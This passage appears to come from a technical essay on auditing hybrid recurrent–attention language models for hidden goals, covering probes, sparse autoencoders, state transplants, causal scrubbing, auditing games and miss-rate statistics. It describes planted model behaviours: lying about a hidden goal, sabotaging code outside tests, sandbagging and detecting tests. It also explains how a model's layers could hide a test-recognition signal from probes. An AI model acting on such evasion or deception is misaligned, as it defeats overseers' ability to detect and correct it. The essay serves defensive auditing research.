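Here v₀ is the token's initial vector, and each later vᵢ is the output of layer i. Each layer has its own learned query vector q, and RMSNorm rescales each output to a standard size. This is attention across depth, where a layer weights earlier layers at the same token instead of earlier tokens.

If three earlier outputs score 4, 0 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 96.5%, 1.8% and 1.8%. Suppose recurrent layer 10 produces a signal that the conversation is a test. In an ordinary model, this signal stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. In a model with Attention Residuals, layers 11 to 39 could all give layer 10's output a very low weight, and layer 40 could give it a very high one. A probe on the input to layer 25 would then pick up almost none of the signal.

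The auditor can avoid this by reading each layer's output before the model mixes it with others. Bosco and Srinivasan's results also support estimating a refusal direction from individual layer outputs. But the model may not keep those outputs for long. To save memory, the Kimi team's version groups layers into blocks and attends to summaries of the blocks, so the auditor has to record each output as the layer produces it.

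The depth weights could be useful evidence because they show which earlier outputs a layer drew on, including recurrent ones. The full version of the method in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) treats the output of each attention layer and each MLP as a separate source. Treating each recurrent layer's output the same way in a hybrid would show how heavily a later layer relied on it. Block summaries make this harder to see because one block can contain both attention and recurrent layers.

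Other developers may adopt the design. Raschka reports that it gave K3 a small but consistent improvement and raised training cost by about 4% and inference cost by 2%.

### Rewriting recurrence as attention

An auditor can also calculate a recurrent layer's equivalent of attention weights. The method comes from Ali and colleagues' work on Mamba. For Mamba-2, in the notation used earlier, it amounts to expanding the update rule until the output is a sum over all tokens so far:

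yₜ = Σₛ (Cₜ · Bₛ)(aₛ₊₁ × … × aₜ) xₛ

The weight on an earlier token s is the match between the current query C and that token's key B, multiplied by every decay since then. In the earlier example, the layer stored the values 3, 5 and 4 under the keys (1,0), (0,1) and (1,0), with a decay of 0.9. For a query of (1,0) at the third token, the weights are 0.81, 0 and 1:

0.81 × 3 + 0 × 5 + 1 × 4 = 6.43

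An auditor who recorded the keys and decays as the model ran can therefore attribute 2.43 to the first token and 4 to the third, which can't be done from the final state alone.

The expansion also works for the delta rule in Qwen3.5 and K3, though each decay becomes a matrix because a new write can erase part of an old one. With a full-strength delta rule, the third token in the example erases the first, and the weights become 0, 0 and 1.

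The *Granite 4.0 Mamba-2 Interpretability Tool*, a public demo, applies Ali and colleagues' formula to a hybrid with 28 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers. It displays the implied weights of the Mamba-2 layers alongside the ordinary weights of the attention layers, so a user can compare all 32 layers on the same prompt. The demo doesn't test whether the patterns in these weights predict what the model does.

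Implied weights need more careful interpretation than ordinary attention weights. No softmax constrains them, so they can be negative and needn't add up to one. Many recurrent layers also run a short convolution first, which mixes each token with the few before it, so a weight on token 300 may partly reflect token 298. As with ordinary attention weights, the weighted token may also already hold a summary of earlier text.

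A full map also takes a lot of computation for long inputs, because it has an entry for every pair of tokens. At 100,000 tokens, each head's map has about 5 billion entries. The weights behind a single output include only one entry per earlier token, so an auditor could calculate them for a few suspicious outputs.

Implied attention shows what a layer retrieved, but not content that is stored in the state and not yet retrieved. An auditor with a saved state can partly overcome this limit by supplying a different query, but it is hard to choose one without knowing what to look for.

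### Lenses and steering

Other standard tools also work on recurrent models with few changes. Paulo and colleagues applied two of them to Mamba in 2024. A tuned lens predicts the next token from a middle layer's activations, which shows how the prediction develops with depth. Contrastive activation addition changes the model's behaviour by adding a difference between average activations, much like the refusal direction. Both methods work on the vectors a layer produces, so they can't show what the state stores for later tokens.

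In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) went further into the recurrent computation. They found a layer in Mamba-130M where information seemed to pass through a narrow set of parameters. They weighted the layer's hidden states by implied attention, then looked for dimensions that varied strongly with the number that sets how much each new token changes the state. Multiplying those dimensions by 2 or 5 raised scores by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, without tuning for any benchmark.

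The steering wasn't very selective, since it amplified the 668 of the layer's 768 dimensions identified as important. The models were also small and mostly built around recurrence or similar mechanisms, and the steering was meant to improve performance. The study shows that changes inside recurrent layers can have useful and fairly general effects, but an auditor would need much finer control to isolate a hidden goal.

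Sunku Mohan and colleagues also disturbed these dimensions while Mamba completed factual statements, such as the capital of a country. Perplexity rose for all nine kinds of fact, by 46% to 475%. In a transformer of similar size, the corresponding test lowered perplexity for seven of the nine. They conclude that Mamba stores knowledge in relatively few, overlapping dimensions. If they are right, an auditor who suppresses one behaviour in a recurrent layer may also damage unrelated knowledge, which would make the result harder to interpret.

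### Sparse autoencoders for hybrids

Probes and steering require the auditor to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires less guesswork. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Researchers then label the features by examining the text that activates them.

Alibaba's Qwen Team has released SAEs for seven of its models under the name *Qwen-Scope* (2026). Four are Qwen3.5 hybrids with 2 to 35 billion parameters. The SAEs read the residual stream at every layer, so they cover what both recurrent and attention layers add. For Qwen3.5-27B, each SAE has about 80,000 features and uses at most 50 or 100 of them to describe a token.

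The team's clearest demonstration was on Qwen3, a transformer family. When a model answering in English slipped into Chinese, the team ranked the features by strength and found a prominent one for Chinese text. Suppressing that feature kept the answer in English.

For three of the four hybrids, the team trained the SAEs on the base model, before the further training that turns it into an assistant. Those SAEs may lack features for a disposition that appears only in the released version. For the fourth, Qwen3.5-27B, the team trained the SAEs on the instruction-tuned model.

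Training SAEs for every layer takes a lot of compute, unlike training simple probes. An SAE for one layer of Qwen3.5-27B has about 840 million parameters if it uses the usual separate encoder and decoder. A set for all 64 layers would have about 54 billion, twice as many as the model itself. Covering only the 16 attention layers would cut that by three-quarters. But the Qwen Team has already trained SAEs for its own models, so an outside auditor of those models mainly has to interpret the features.

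Unlike *Qwen-Scope*, the SAE in *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) reads the recurrent state. To store a token, Qwen3.5's recurrent layers add to this state a matrix formed from one key and one value. *WriteSAE* learns a dictionary of matrices with the same form, called atoms, and describes the state as a combination of them. In principle, it could therefore list content that no query has retrieved yet.

To test whether the atoms mattered to the model's predictions, Young replaced a write in the state of Qwen3.5-0.8B with the most active atom. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, the final predictions were closer to normal with the atom than with the write deleted. Doing better than deletion is a fairly weak test. In one layer, the atom preserved much but not all of the write's effect, with a median KL divergence from normal of 0.40, compared with 1.09 when the write was deleted and 2.02 when a random matrix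 replaced it.

Young also derived a formula for how much an atom will raise or lower the score of a particular word later on:

Δ ≈ G × (w · q) × (v · u)

G is the product of the decays since the write, w is the atom's key part, v is its value part, q is the later query, and u is the word's output vector. For eight atoms in the small Qwen model, the formula explained about 98% of the variation in the measured effects. The formula describes waiting content well. While w and q are perpendicular, the atom has no effect, but an auditor can already calculate v · u to see which words the atom would promote if a query read it.

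The method isn't ready for an audit, though. In one head of the larger Qwen3.5-4B, inserting an atom beat deletion only 48% of the time, which is about chance, and the formula failed there and on Mamba-2. Retraining the SAE from a different random start produced similar types of atoms, but fewer than 1% of the individual atoms matched, so an auditor who found a suspicious atom might not find it again after retraining.

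Coverage is also small. Young trained dictionaries for 48 of the 288 recurrent heads in Qwen3.5-0.8B, and K3 has 6,624 such heads. The atoms Young describes responded to things like punctuation and newly introduced names. Strengthening features linked to sentence boundaries in Qwen3.5-4B reduced line breaks by a third, but strengthening proper-noun features in another head had no effect. Nobody has reported an atom for deception or for recognizing tests.

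### Copying and translating states

An auditor can transplant a state from one run into another without understanding what it contains, and transplants have already redirected a hybrid's lookups and changed the language it writes in. However, the auditor needs a second run that differs in the right way, and for an unknown goal, it may be hard to know what that run should be.

Software errors are easier to deal with. Kvedaras and Rasymas began by copying each model's own cache and state back into it, and confirmed that the scores for the next token didn't change at all. A check like this should reveal when software silently ignores a restored state.

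Their main experiments moved a conversation from one model to another. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B have recurrent states of the same shape, so the researchers copied each head's state S with a small correction:

S′ = A S B

A and B are matrices fitted on conversations that both models had read. With these matrices and a translated KV cache, the second model continued a conversation about as well as if it had read it itself. It retrieved a hidden sentence perfectly from as far back as 128,000 tokens. The main exception was refusals in about 6% of cases, which Kvedaras and Rasymas describe as inherited from the first model. Refusal can therefore transfer with a model's memory, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the state from that of the cache.

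*LatentPort* (2026) describes a transfer between two hybrids with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Validation tests selected a version that translated the KV cache but copied the recurrent state unchanged. This suggests that related models store information in similar ways, although the selection rule favored translating fewer parts when results were nearly tied.

Kimi-VL has no recurrent layers, so Kvedaras and Rasymas had no state to copy from it to Kimi-Linear. They predicted the input each recurrent layer would have received at every token, then ran the layer on those inputs to build its state. Leaving the states at zero raised the KL divergence from 0.082 to 0.344. Kimi-Linear has the same type of recurrent layer as K3, so this is some evidence that K3's recurrent state matters in ordinary conversation too.

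These methods exist to save time when a service switches models. An auditor could try using them to move a suspicious model's state into a related model with better tools, then question that model about what it had received. But translation can preserve the general sense and lose the detail. In the Kimi experiment, the second model at first recalled a six-digit code only 9% of the time. Recall rose to 99% once the translator also recovered the exact tokens. A state that seemed harmless after translation might have lost the detail the auditor was looking for.

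### Deception probes on hybrids

The most direct evidence on detecting deception in hybrids comes from probes on the residual stream. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested such probes on nine hybrids from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3 families. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had good reason to know was false. The probes read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of each model's depth, but not the recurrent state.

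In the main test, an agent worked on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another. After each action, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, then compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random dishonest example above a random honest one. The best probe reached 98.7% on one set of tasks, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions.

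At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the hidden-task steps than Kimi K3 did by reading the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold for that rate on the same data they used for testing, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

This is good evidence for a readout audit, since readings at six depths were enough to detect many lies without examining either kind of layer separately. On K3, probes that combined several layers and tokens reached an AUROC of 0.98, while averaging separate linear probes gave 0.89. The different designs performed about equally well on the other large models. Attention Residuals could partly explain K3's gap, because a single layer's input may leave out something that later layers use, but nobody has tested this.

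The researchers also tested eight planted-behaviour models based on the hybrid Qwen3.6-27B. Each had a hidden goal and denied it. The probes had to distinguish a false denial of the model's real goal from a true denial of some other goal. Their AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five models, 81% and 83% on two others, and 63% on the last. A simpler method, which compared how likely the model was to admit or deny lying in its next answer, did about as well overall.

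One of these models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and behaved normally with free users. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught 94% of the false denials when the system prompt described a business customer, but only 2% when it described a free user. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would therefore have missed nearly all the false denials, even though the model's weights were the same in both cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-user persona may not represent the goal as its own.

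A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested probes on transcripts of agents reporting on everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a 1% false-positive rate it detected only 18.9% of the transcripts that contained a false claim. The false-positive rate applies to each turn, and the agents took 16 turns on average, so false alarms add up over a task. The last column assumes that false alarms on different turns are independent.

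| False-positive rate per turn | Transcripts with false claims detected | Chance of a false alarm in 16 honest turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 15% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 28% |
| 5% | 100% | 56% |

Only 37 transcripts contained false claims, so 18.9% is seven transcripts. Zhang and colleagues fed transcripts from Google's Gemini models into another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations at one layer, not the agents' own activations. The result shows that probes on a second model can detect some false reports, but it gives little evidence about what happened inside the model that wrote them. GLM-4.7-Flash probably isn't a hybrid, since the larger GLM-4.7 has attention in every layer and the first GLM hybrid that Kvedaras and Rasymas list dates from August 2026.

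*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on ordinary transformers. The best general-purpose probe had an average AUROC of 0.721 across ten kinds of test. Choosing the best probe for each test after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. The instructions used to produce the training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice among three layers.

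*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found an even larger gap. Probes trained on one collection of lies and tested on four others had average AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.48, worse than guessing. Probes trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half averaged 0.93. The activations contained the information needed to detect the lies, but the first group of probes had learned the wrong pattern.

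None of these four studies trained a probe on a recurrent state, so they can't show whether such a probe would catch lies that probes on the residual stream miss. Moustafa's results suggest that access to the state wouldn't be enough. An auditor would still need to train the probe on examples of the right kind of lie, which are hard to get for a goal that nobody has identified.

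## What evidence would justify the narrower audit?

Nobody can test whether the attention layers are "enough" until someone says what they have to be enough for. A testable claim names a model and a class of behaviour, such as sabotage that depends on signs that nobody is watching. It then says that an audit of the attention layers finds nearly everything that an audit of all the layers would find, and sets a limit on the miss rate:

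miss rate = cases that only the full audit finds ÷ all cases that the full audit finds

Suppose researchers plant one hidden behaviour in each of 100 copies of a model. The full audit finds 60 of the behaviours, and the attention-focused audit finds 57 of those 60 and no others. The miss rate relative to the full audit is 5%, even though the narrower audit overlooks 43 of the 100. A low miss rate can therefore justify narrowing an audit without showing that either audit is reliable.

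The claim also has to be about a specific narrow audit, because a heads-only audit and a readout audit could have very different miss rates. It needs a limit on false alarms too, since an auditor could avoid every miss by calling every model dangerous. Auditors should be able to spend the time they save by skipping the recurrent layers on the rest of the narrow audit, because that saving is the reason for narrowing it.

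### Ablation

The easiest test to run is the one described earlier, in which the auditor blocks the KV cache and the recurrent state in turn just after the cue for a planted behaviour. The claim passes if the model still misbehaves when the state is blocked but stops when the cache is blocked. As the removal tests on Qwen3.5-27B showed, a pass wouldn't establish that the recurrent layers play no part when nothing is blocked.

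*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, recommends a less disruptive form of ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input. The replacement resembles what later layers normally receive, but it doesn't depend on the current input.

### Two-way transplants

A stronger test compares two runs of the same planted-behaviour model. In one early line of the prompt, the auditor tells the model that the code is for a test in the first run and for customers in the second. The rest of the prompt is the same. The model writes sound code in the first run (the honest run) and sabotages it in the second (the deceptive run). The auditor then combines the KV cache from each run with the recurrent state from the other, and gives the model the same next request with each combination.

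| What carries the cue | Deceptive cache, honest state | Honest cache, deceptive state |
|---|---|---|
| The cache | Sabotage | Sound code |
| The recurrent state | Sound code | Sabotage |
| Both together | Sound code | Sound code |
| Either one | Sabotage | Sabotage |

The narrow audit is justified only if the results match the pattern in the top row. An auditor who tests only the combination with the deceptive cache would miss the bottom-row pattern, in which the reverse combination also produces sabotage, because the first result alone looks like a pass.

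This is the state-swap design that separated facts from language in Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, the researchers also ran a control that an audit should copy. They reassembled a cache and a state from the same context and confirmed that the model answered as usual, so the swapping procedure itself did no damage.

Even if a model passes the swap test, its attention weights could still be misleading, because the cache may contain summaries that recurrent layers wrote. The two halves also start to mix as soon as the model processes new text, since each recurrent layer receives whatever the attention layers below it have added. The model's first decision after the swap is therefore better evidence than the end of a long answer.

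The same paper cautions that its results cover what each pathway contributes to the model's output, not everything it stores, so a passing result doesn't rule out unused information in the recurrent state.

### Causal scrubbing

Before ignoring most of the model, an auditor needs evidence that an explanation of the behaviour is complete. Transplants show only which pathway the behaviour follows. Causal scrubbing tests completeness by simultaneously replacing everything that is irrelevant according to the explanation and checking whether the behaviour persists.

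In a simplified version of Redwood Research's example, a model receives three numbers and outputs yes if the first or second is greater than 3. The proposed explanation is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and the third doesn't matter. If this is right, replacing A's output on the input (5, 6, 7) with its output on (8, 0, 4) shouldn't change the model's answer, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Nor should replacing anything that depends only on the third number with its value on a random input. The method makes as many of these replacements as the explanation allows and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

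Explanations of how a model works often do worse in tests than researchers expect. Redwood Research tested a three-claim account of how a small transformer judges whether parentheses are balanced. Two different pairs of the claims recovered 88% and 84% of the model's performance, but all three together recovered only 72%. A simple account of induction, in which a model continues a pattern from earlier in the text, recovered 35%. Adding routes it had left out raised this to 86%.

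The second result is the relevant one for hybrids, because an attention-focused audit assumes that the routes it leaves out don't matter. In that result, a plausible explanation had left out most of what mattered.

In a hybrid, the explanation to test is that the recurrent layers process ordinary language but carry no information about the cue. To test this, the auditor would replace each recurrent layer's output with its output on a conversation that is identical except for the cue, leave the attention layers alone, and see whether the sabotage continues. Testing the broader explanation that the recurrent layers are irrelevant to everything would require replacements that turn the model's output into nonsense.

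If a model sabotages 2% of its tasks, an explanation that predicts no sabotage is right on 98% of them. The auditor should therefore score the explanation separately on the tasks that trigger sabotage and on the matching tasks that don't.

An explanation can score well under causal scrubbing and still be wrong. The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If every test conversation in the data is also unusually tidy, a component that detects tidiness will look like one that detects tests. An explanation can also score too well if it leaves out components that work against the behaviour.

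Buck Shlegeris, one of the post's authors, wrote in a later comment that he still considered this the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of models larger than toy models. He recommended judging techniques by their performance on practical tasks instead. For an auditor, that task is finding the hidden behaviour.

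### What auditing games have found

In an auditing game, one group plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a hidden objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes this objective as pleasing the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The teams' evidence included the features of a sparse autoencoder.

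Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the game into a repeatable benchmark, *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation, in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two versions learned the behaviour from chats that demonstrate it, and two from documents that describe it. They then trained all 56 models not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method.

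The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
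| Forcing the first words of the answer, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without inspecting the model's internals. Tools that did inspect them helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, where they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse.

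Internal evidence sometimes determined whether the agent found the problem. The agent discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs when it could force the first words of the model's answers. In another model, which cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent failed to work out what they meant. An auditor can therefore miss a problem by reasoning poorly about good evidence, and more access wouldn't fix that.

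*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) used human teams and included harmless models. A red team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on tests. The red team also gave some of the five odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

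Probes for deception did better than reading transcripts, but harmless habits also triggered them, and nobody would have noticed these false alarms if the game hadn't included harmless models. Training each model on the test itself worked best. A single correct demonstration restored the sandbaggers' full performance, and the auditors didn't need to know which layers were responsible for the underperformance.

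Neither AuditBench nor the sandbagging game included a hybrid model. AuditBench's internal tools worked on activations at one or two depths, so their results don't show how much an auditor could learn from attention weights alone.

Researchers have built hybrids with planted behaviours, including Donnelly and colleagues' model that marks suspected tests with a section sign and Hollinsworth and colleagues' eight models with hidden goals. In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) found that in one backdoored Qwen3.5-4B, text the model was supposed to ignore still reached its answers through the recurrent state despite reduced attention. He also found that the strongest backdoor left an obvious mark in the attention weights. None of these studies ran a blind audit comparing access to different layers.

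### A blind audit of hybrids

A test of the narrower audit would give three groups of auditors different access to the same hybrid models with planted behaviours. One group would see only the attention layers, another the residual stream at every layer, and the third everything, including recurrent states. Some of the models would be harmless but have distracting habits.

A comparison group with no internal access is also necessary. If every group found half of the behaviours just by chatting with the model, the attention group would appear to miss nothing, but only because no group needed the internals. The informative cases are the behaviours that the full-access group finds and the chat-only group doesn't.

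Cases where internal tools make a difference may be rare. On the AuditBench models where these tools helped most, they added 6.7 percentage points. At that rate, researchers would need to plant about 900 behaviours to get 60 informative cases. They could plant fewer by choosing behaviours that are hard to find in conversation, or by giving the auditing groups recorded activations without letting them chat with the model. The second option is less realistic but much more sensitive to differences in access.

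Some of the planted behaviours must depend on the recurrent state, because the narrower audit is most likely to miss those. Researchers could build them with a version of Lee and colleagues' auxiliary loss. Before the game, they should use two-way transplants to confirm that each of these behaviours follows the state.

They should also confirm that each model shows its planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models with criteria set in advance. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to trigger prompts, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. If an auditor finds nothing in a model that rarely shows its behaviour, the reason may be that the behaviour was poorly planted.

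A pass in this audit would support the claim most directly, because the audit measures what auditors find rather than what a component does. The result would apply only to auditors with similar skill and tools who are looking for similar behaviours.

### How many cases are enough?

If the narrow audit misses a fraction m of cases, the chance that it misses none of n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

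(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Here n counts only cases that the full audit found. If the full audit finds half of the planted behaviours, getting 60 usable cases takes about 120 models with planted behaviours.

The cases also have to be independent. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, and an audit that can find flattery in one version will probably find it in the others. The right bound after a perfect score there would be between 5% and 19%. Running the same audit 16 times on one model measures the auditor's reliability, but still counts as one case. Donnelly and colleagues' model gives a separate label for every prompt, so researchers could easily collect thousands of results, but they would all describe a single planted behaviour.

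One miss in 60 cases raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 5% to 7.7%. With one miss, the researchers would need 93 cases to keep the bound at 5%. An audit with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of missing none in 60 cases, so a fair test of a good audit should include more.

The biggest problem is that the test set may include too few behaviours that depend on the recurrent state. Suppose that only 6 of 60 behaviours do, and the narrow audit finds all 60. The upper bound on the miss rate is 5% overall, but 39% for behaviours that depend on the state, because only six were tested. If naturally arising deception mostly uses the state, 39% is the relevant figure. Researchers should therefore report a bound for each kind of behaviour, and 60 state-dependent cases would be a reasonable minimum for a 5% claim.

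Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including those from a practice game, and one team of auditors can't support a statistical guarantee, and a similarly sized audit of hybrid models couldn't either.

### Planted behaviours and natural ones

These bounds apply only to behaviours like the planted ones. Researchers cannot use them to estimate how often a goal that arises by accident would use the recurrent state, however many behaviours they plant.

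Planted behaviours are probably easier to find in some respects. Researchers usually plant them by fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples, and *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found that the resulting changes in behaviour are concentrated in a few directions in the weights. A goal that developed throughout training could be much more spread out.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a quirk affects how easily tools can read it from a model's activations. They used seven methods to give small models the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched how often each version showed its quirk. Readability still varied widely. Mixing the relevant examples into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural quirk would arise, often made the quirk harder to read than training on them afterwards.

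Planting can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that in 80 models with a planted decision rule, scores for general conversation fell to 86% of the original model's, and written reasoning became easy to tell apart from the original's. In another set of 19 models, a tool that translates activations into likely words worked better on those that had kept more of their general ability. An audit tool can therefore look worse than it is because the model is damaged, or better because training left unnatural traces.

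Wang and colleagues recommend training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of on demonstrations alone, then moving the weights partway back towards the original:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_planted

At q = 1 the model keeps the full planted behaviour, and at q = 0 it is the original model. Researchers can lower q until the model behaves normally in all other respects, as long as the planted behaviour remains.

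There are also reasons to expect errors in the other direction. Taylor and colleagues point out that a red team can train a model directly to hide something, which may make that model harder to catch than one that started sandbagging by accident and reasons about it in writing. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it's unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

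When researchers plant a behaviour in a hybrid model, their choice of which layers to train may determine where the behaviour ends up. Training the attention layers is often the most efficient option, but if every planted case is made that way, the attention-focused audit will have an unfair advantage. The planted cases should therefore include models in which researchers trained only the attention layers, only the recurrent layers, only the MLPs, or the whole model.

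### What would refute the claim?

One confirmed miss refutes a claim that the narrow audit never misses anything. Rejecting a claim that it misses at most 5% of cases takes more misses. If the true miss rate were 5%, seven or more misses in 60 cases would happen only about 3% of the time, so seven would be good grounds for rejecting the claim. One to six misses in 60 cases would neither establish the claim nor refute it.

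Which behaviours the narrow audit misses can be more informative than how many it misses. Four misses spread over all kinds of behaviour may only mean that the team was unlucky or careless. But if all four were among ten behaviours that depend on the recurrent state, that would suggest the audit is poor at detecting that kind of behaviour, and the developer should stop using it for that purpose, whatever the overall miss rate.

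The less demanding tests can also count against the claim. If sabotage follows the recurrent state in a two-way transplant, auditing only the attention heads is no longer justified for that behaviour. A readout audit might still be justified, because the cue could be readable in the residual stream when the model acts on it, but the blind audit would have to establish that.

### When to test again

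Because fine-tuning can shift work between attention and the recurrent state, any substantial further training calls for a new test.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, calls for one too. Szablewski and colleagues used it to transfer quirks from trained models to models with a different architecture. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in the distilled ones, although both showed the quirks about equally often. These were ordinary transformers, but evidence from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano models suggests that distillation can also change what recurrent layers do.

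Scale is harder to deal with, because planting and auditing 60 behaviours in Kimi K3 would take far more computing power than in a model with 4 billion parameters. A smaller relative would be easier to test but might not represent K3, since the division of work changed with size in both the Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 families. Researchers can use a small model to develop the tests, but they need at least some cases in K3 to support the claim about it. They would also need separate cases for the sparse attention in K3.1 Pro.

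Repeating the whole blind audit for every release is probably unrealistic. A developer could instead keep a fixed set of planted behaviours, add them to each new version, and rerun the two-way transplants. If the results change, the earlier miss rate no longer applies, and the developer should go back to full audits until a new blind test is complete.

### A staged audit

Until someone has done this work, a developer with limited time could still start with the attention layers. Unlike in an attention-first audit, the developer would also do some inspection of the recurrent layers even when the attention layers show no problems.

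In the first stage, the auditor would run behavioural tests, examine attention weights, and probe the residual stream at every layer. They would also save recurrent states at intervals.

The auditor would then examine the recurrent states of some randomly chosen sessions, regardless of what the opening stage had found. A sensible first step is to swap all the recurrent states at once between sessions that look like tests and sessions that look like ordinary use, and check whether behaviour changes. Swapping them all also catches effects that depend on several blocks together. If the behaviour changes, the auditor can swap smaller groups of layers to narrow down the source.

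Suspicious results from either stage would lead to a full inspection. Choosing the location of the checks at random each time makes them hard to avoid, whether by a developer's design or as a side effect of training.

The benefit depends on how much the auditor samples. The earlier example of an attention-first audit assumed a 30% chance of suspicion at the first pass and a 90% success rate for full inspection. If the auditor also fully inspects a random fraction f of the models that look clean, the share caught becomes:

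0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7f)

Inspecting a fifth of the clean-looking models raises the share caught from 27% to about 40%, and inspecting half raises it to about 59%. Both are well short of the 90% caught by inspecting them all, so sampling alone isn't a good enough safeguard for a model that could do serious harm.

Sampling also produces evidence about the narrow audit itself. If full inspection of 60 randomly chosen models that looked clean in the narrow audit finds nothing, the developer can be 95% confident that full inspection would find problems in fewer than 5% of such models. This evidence would come from real models instead of planted cases, but it would cover only problems that full inspection can find. If full inspection did find a problem in the recurrent layers of one of these models, the developer would have reason to expand the sample immediately.
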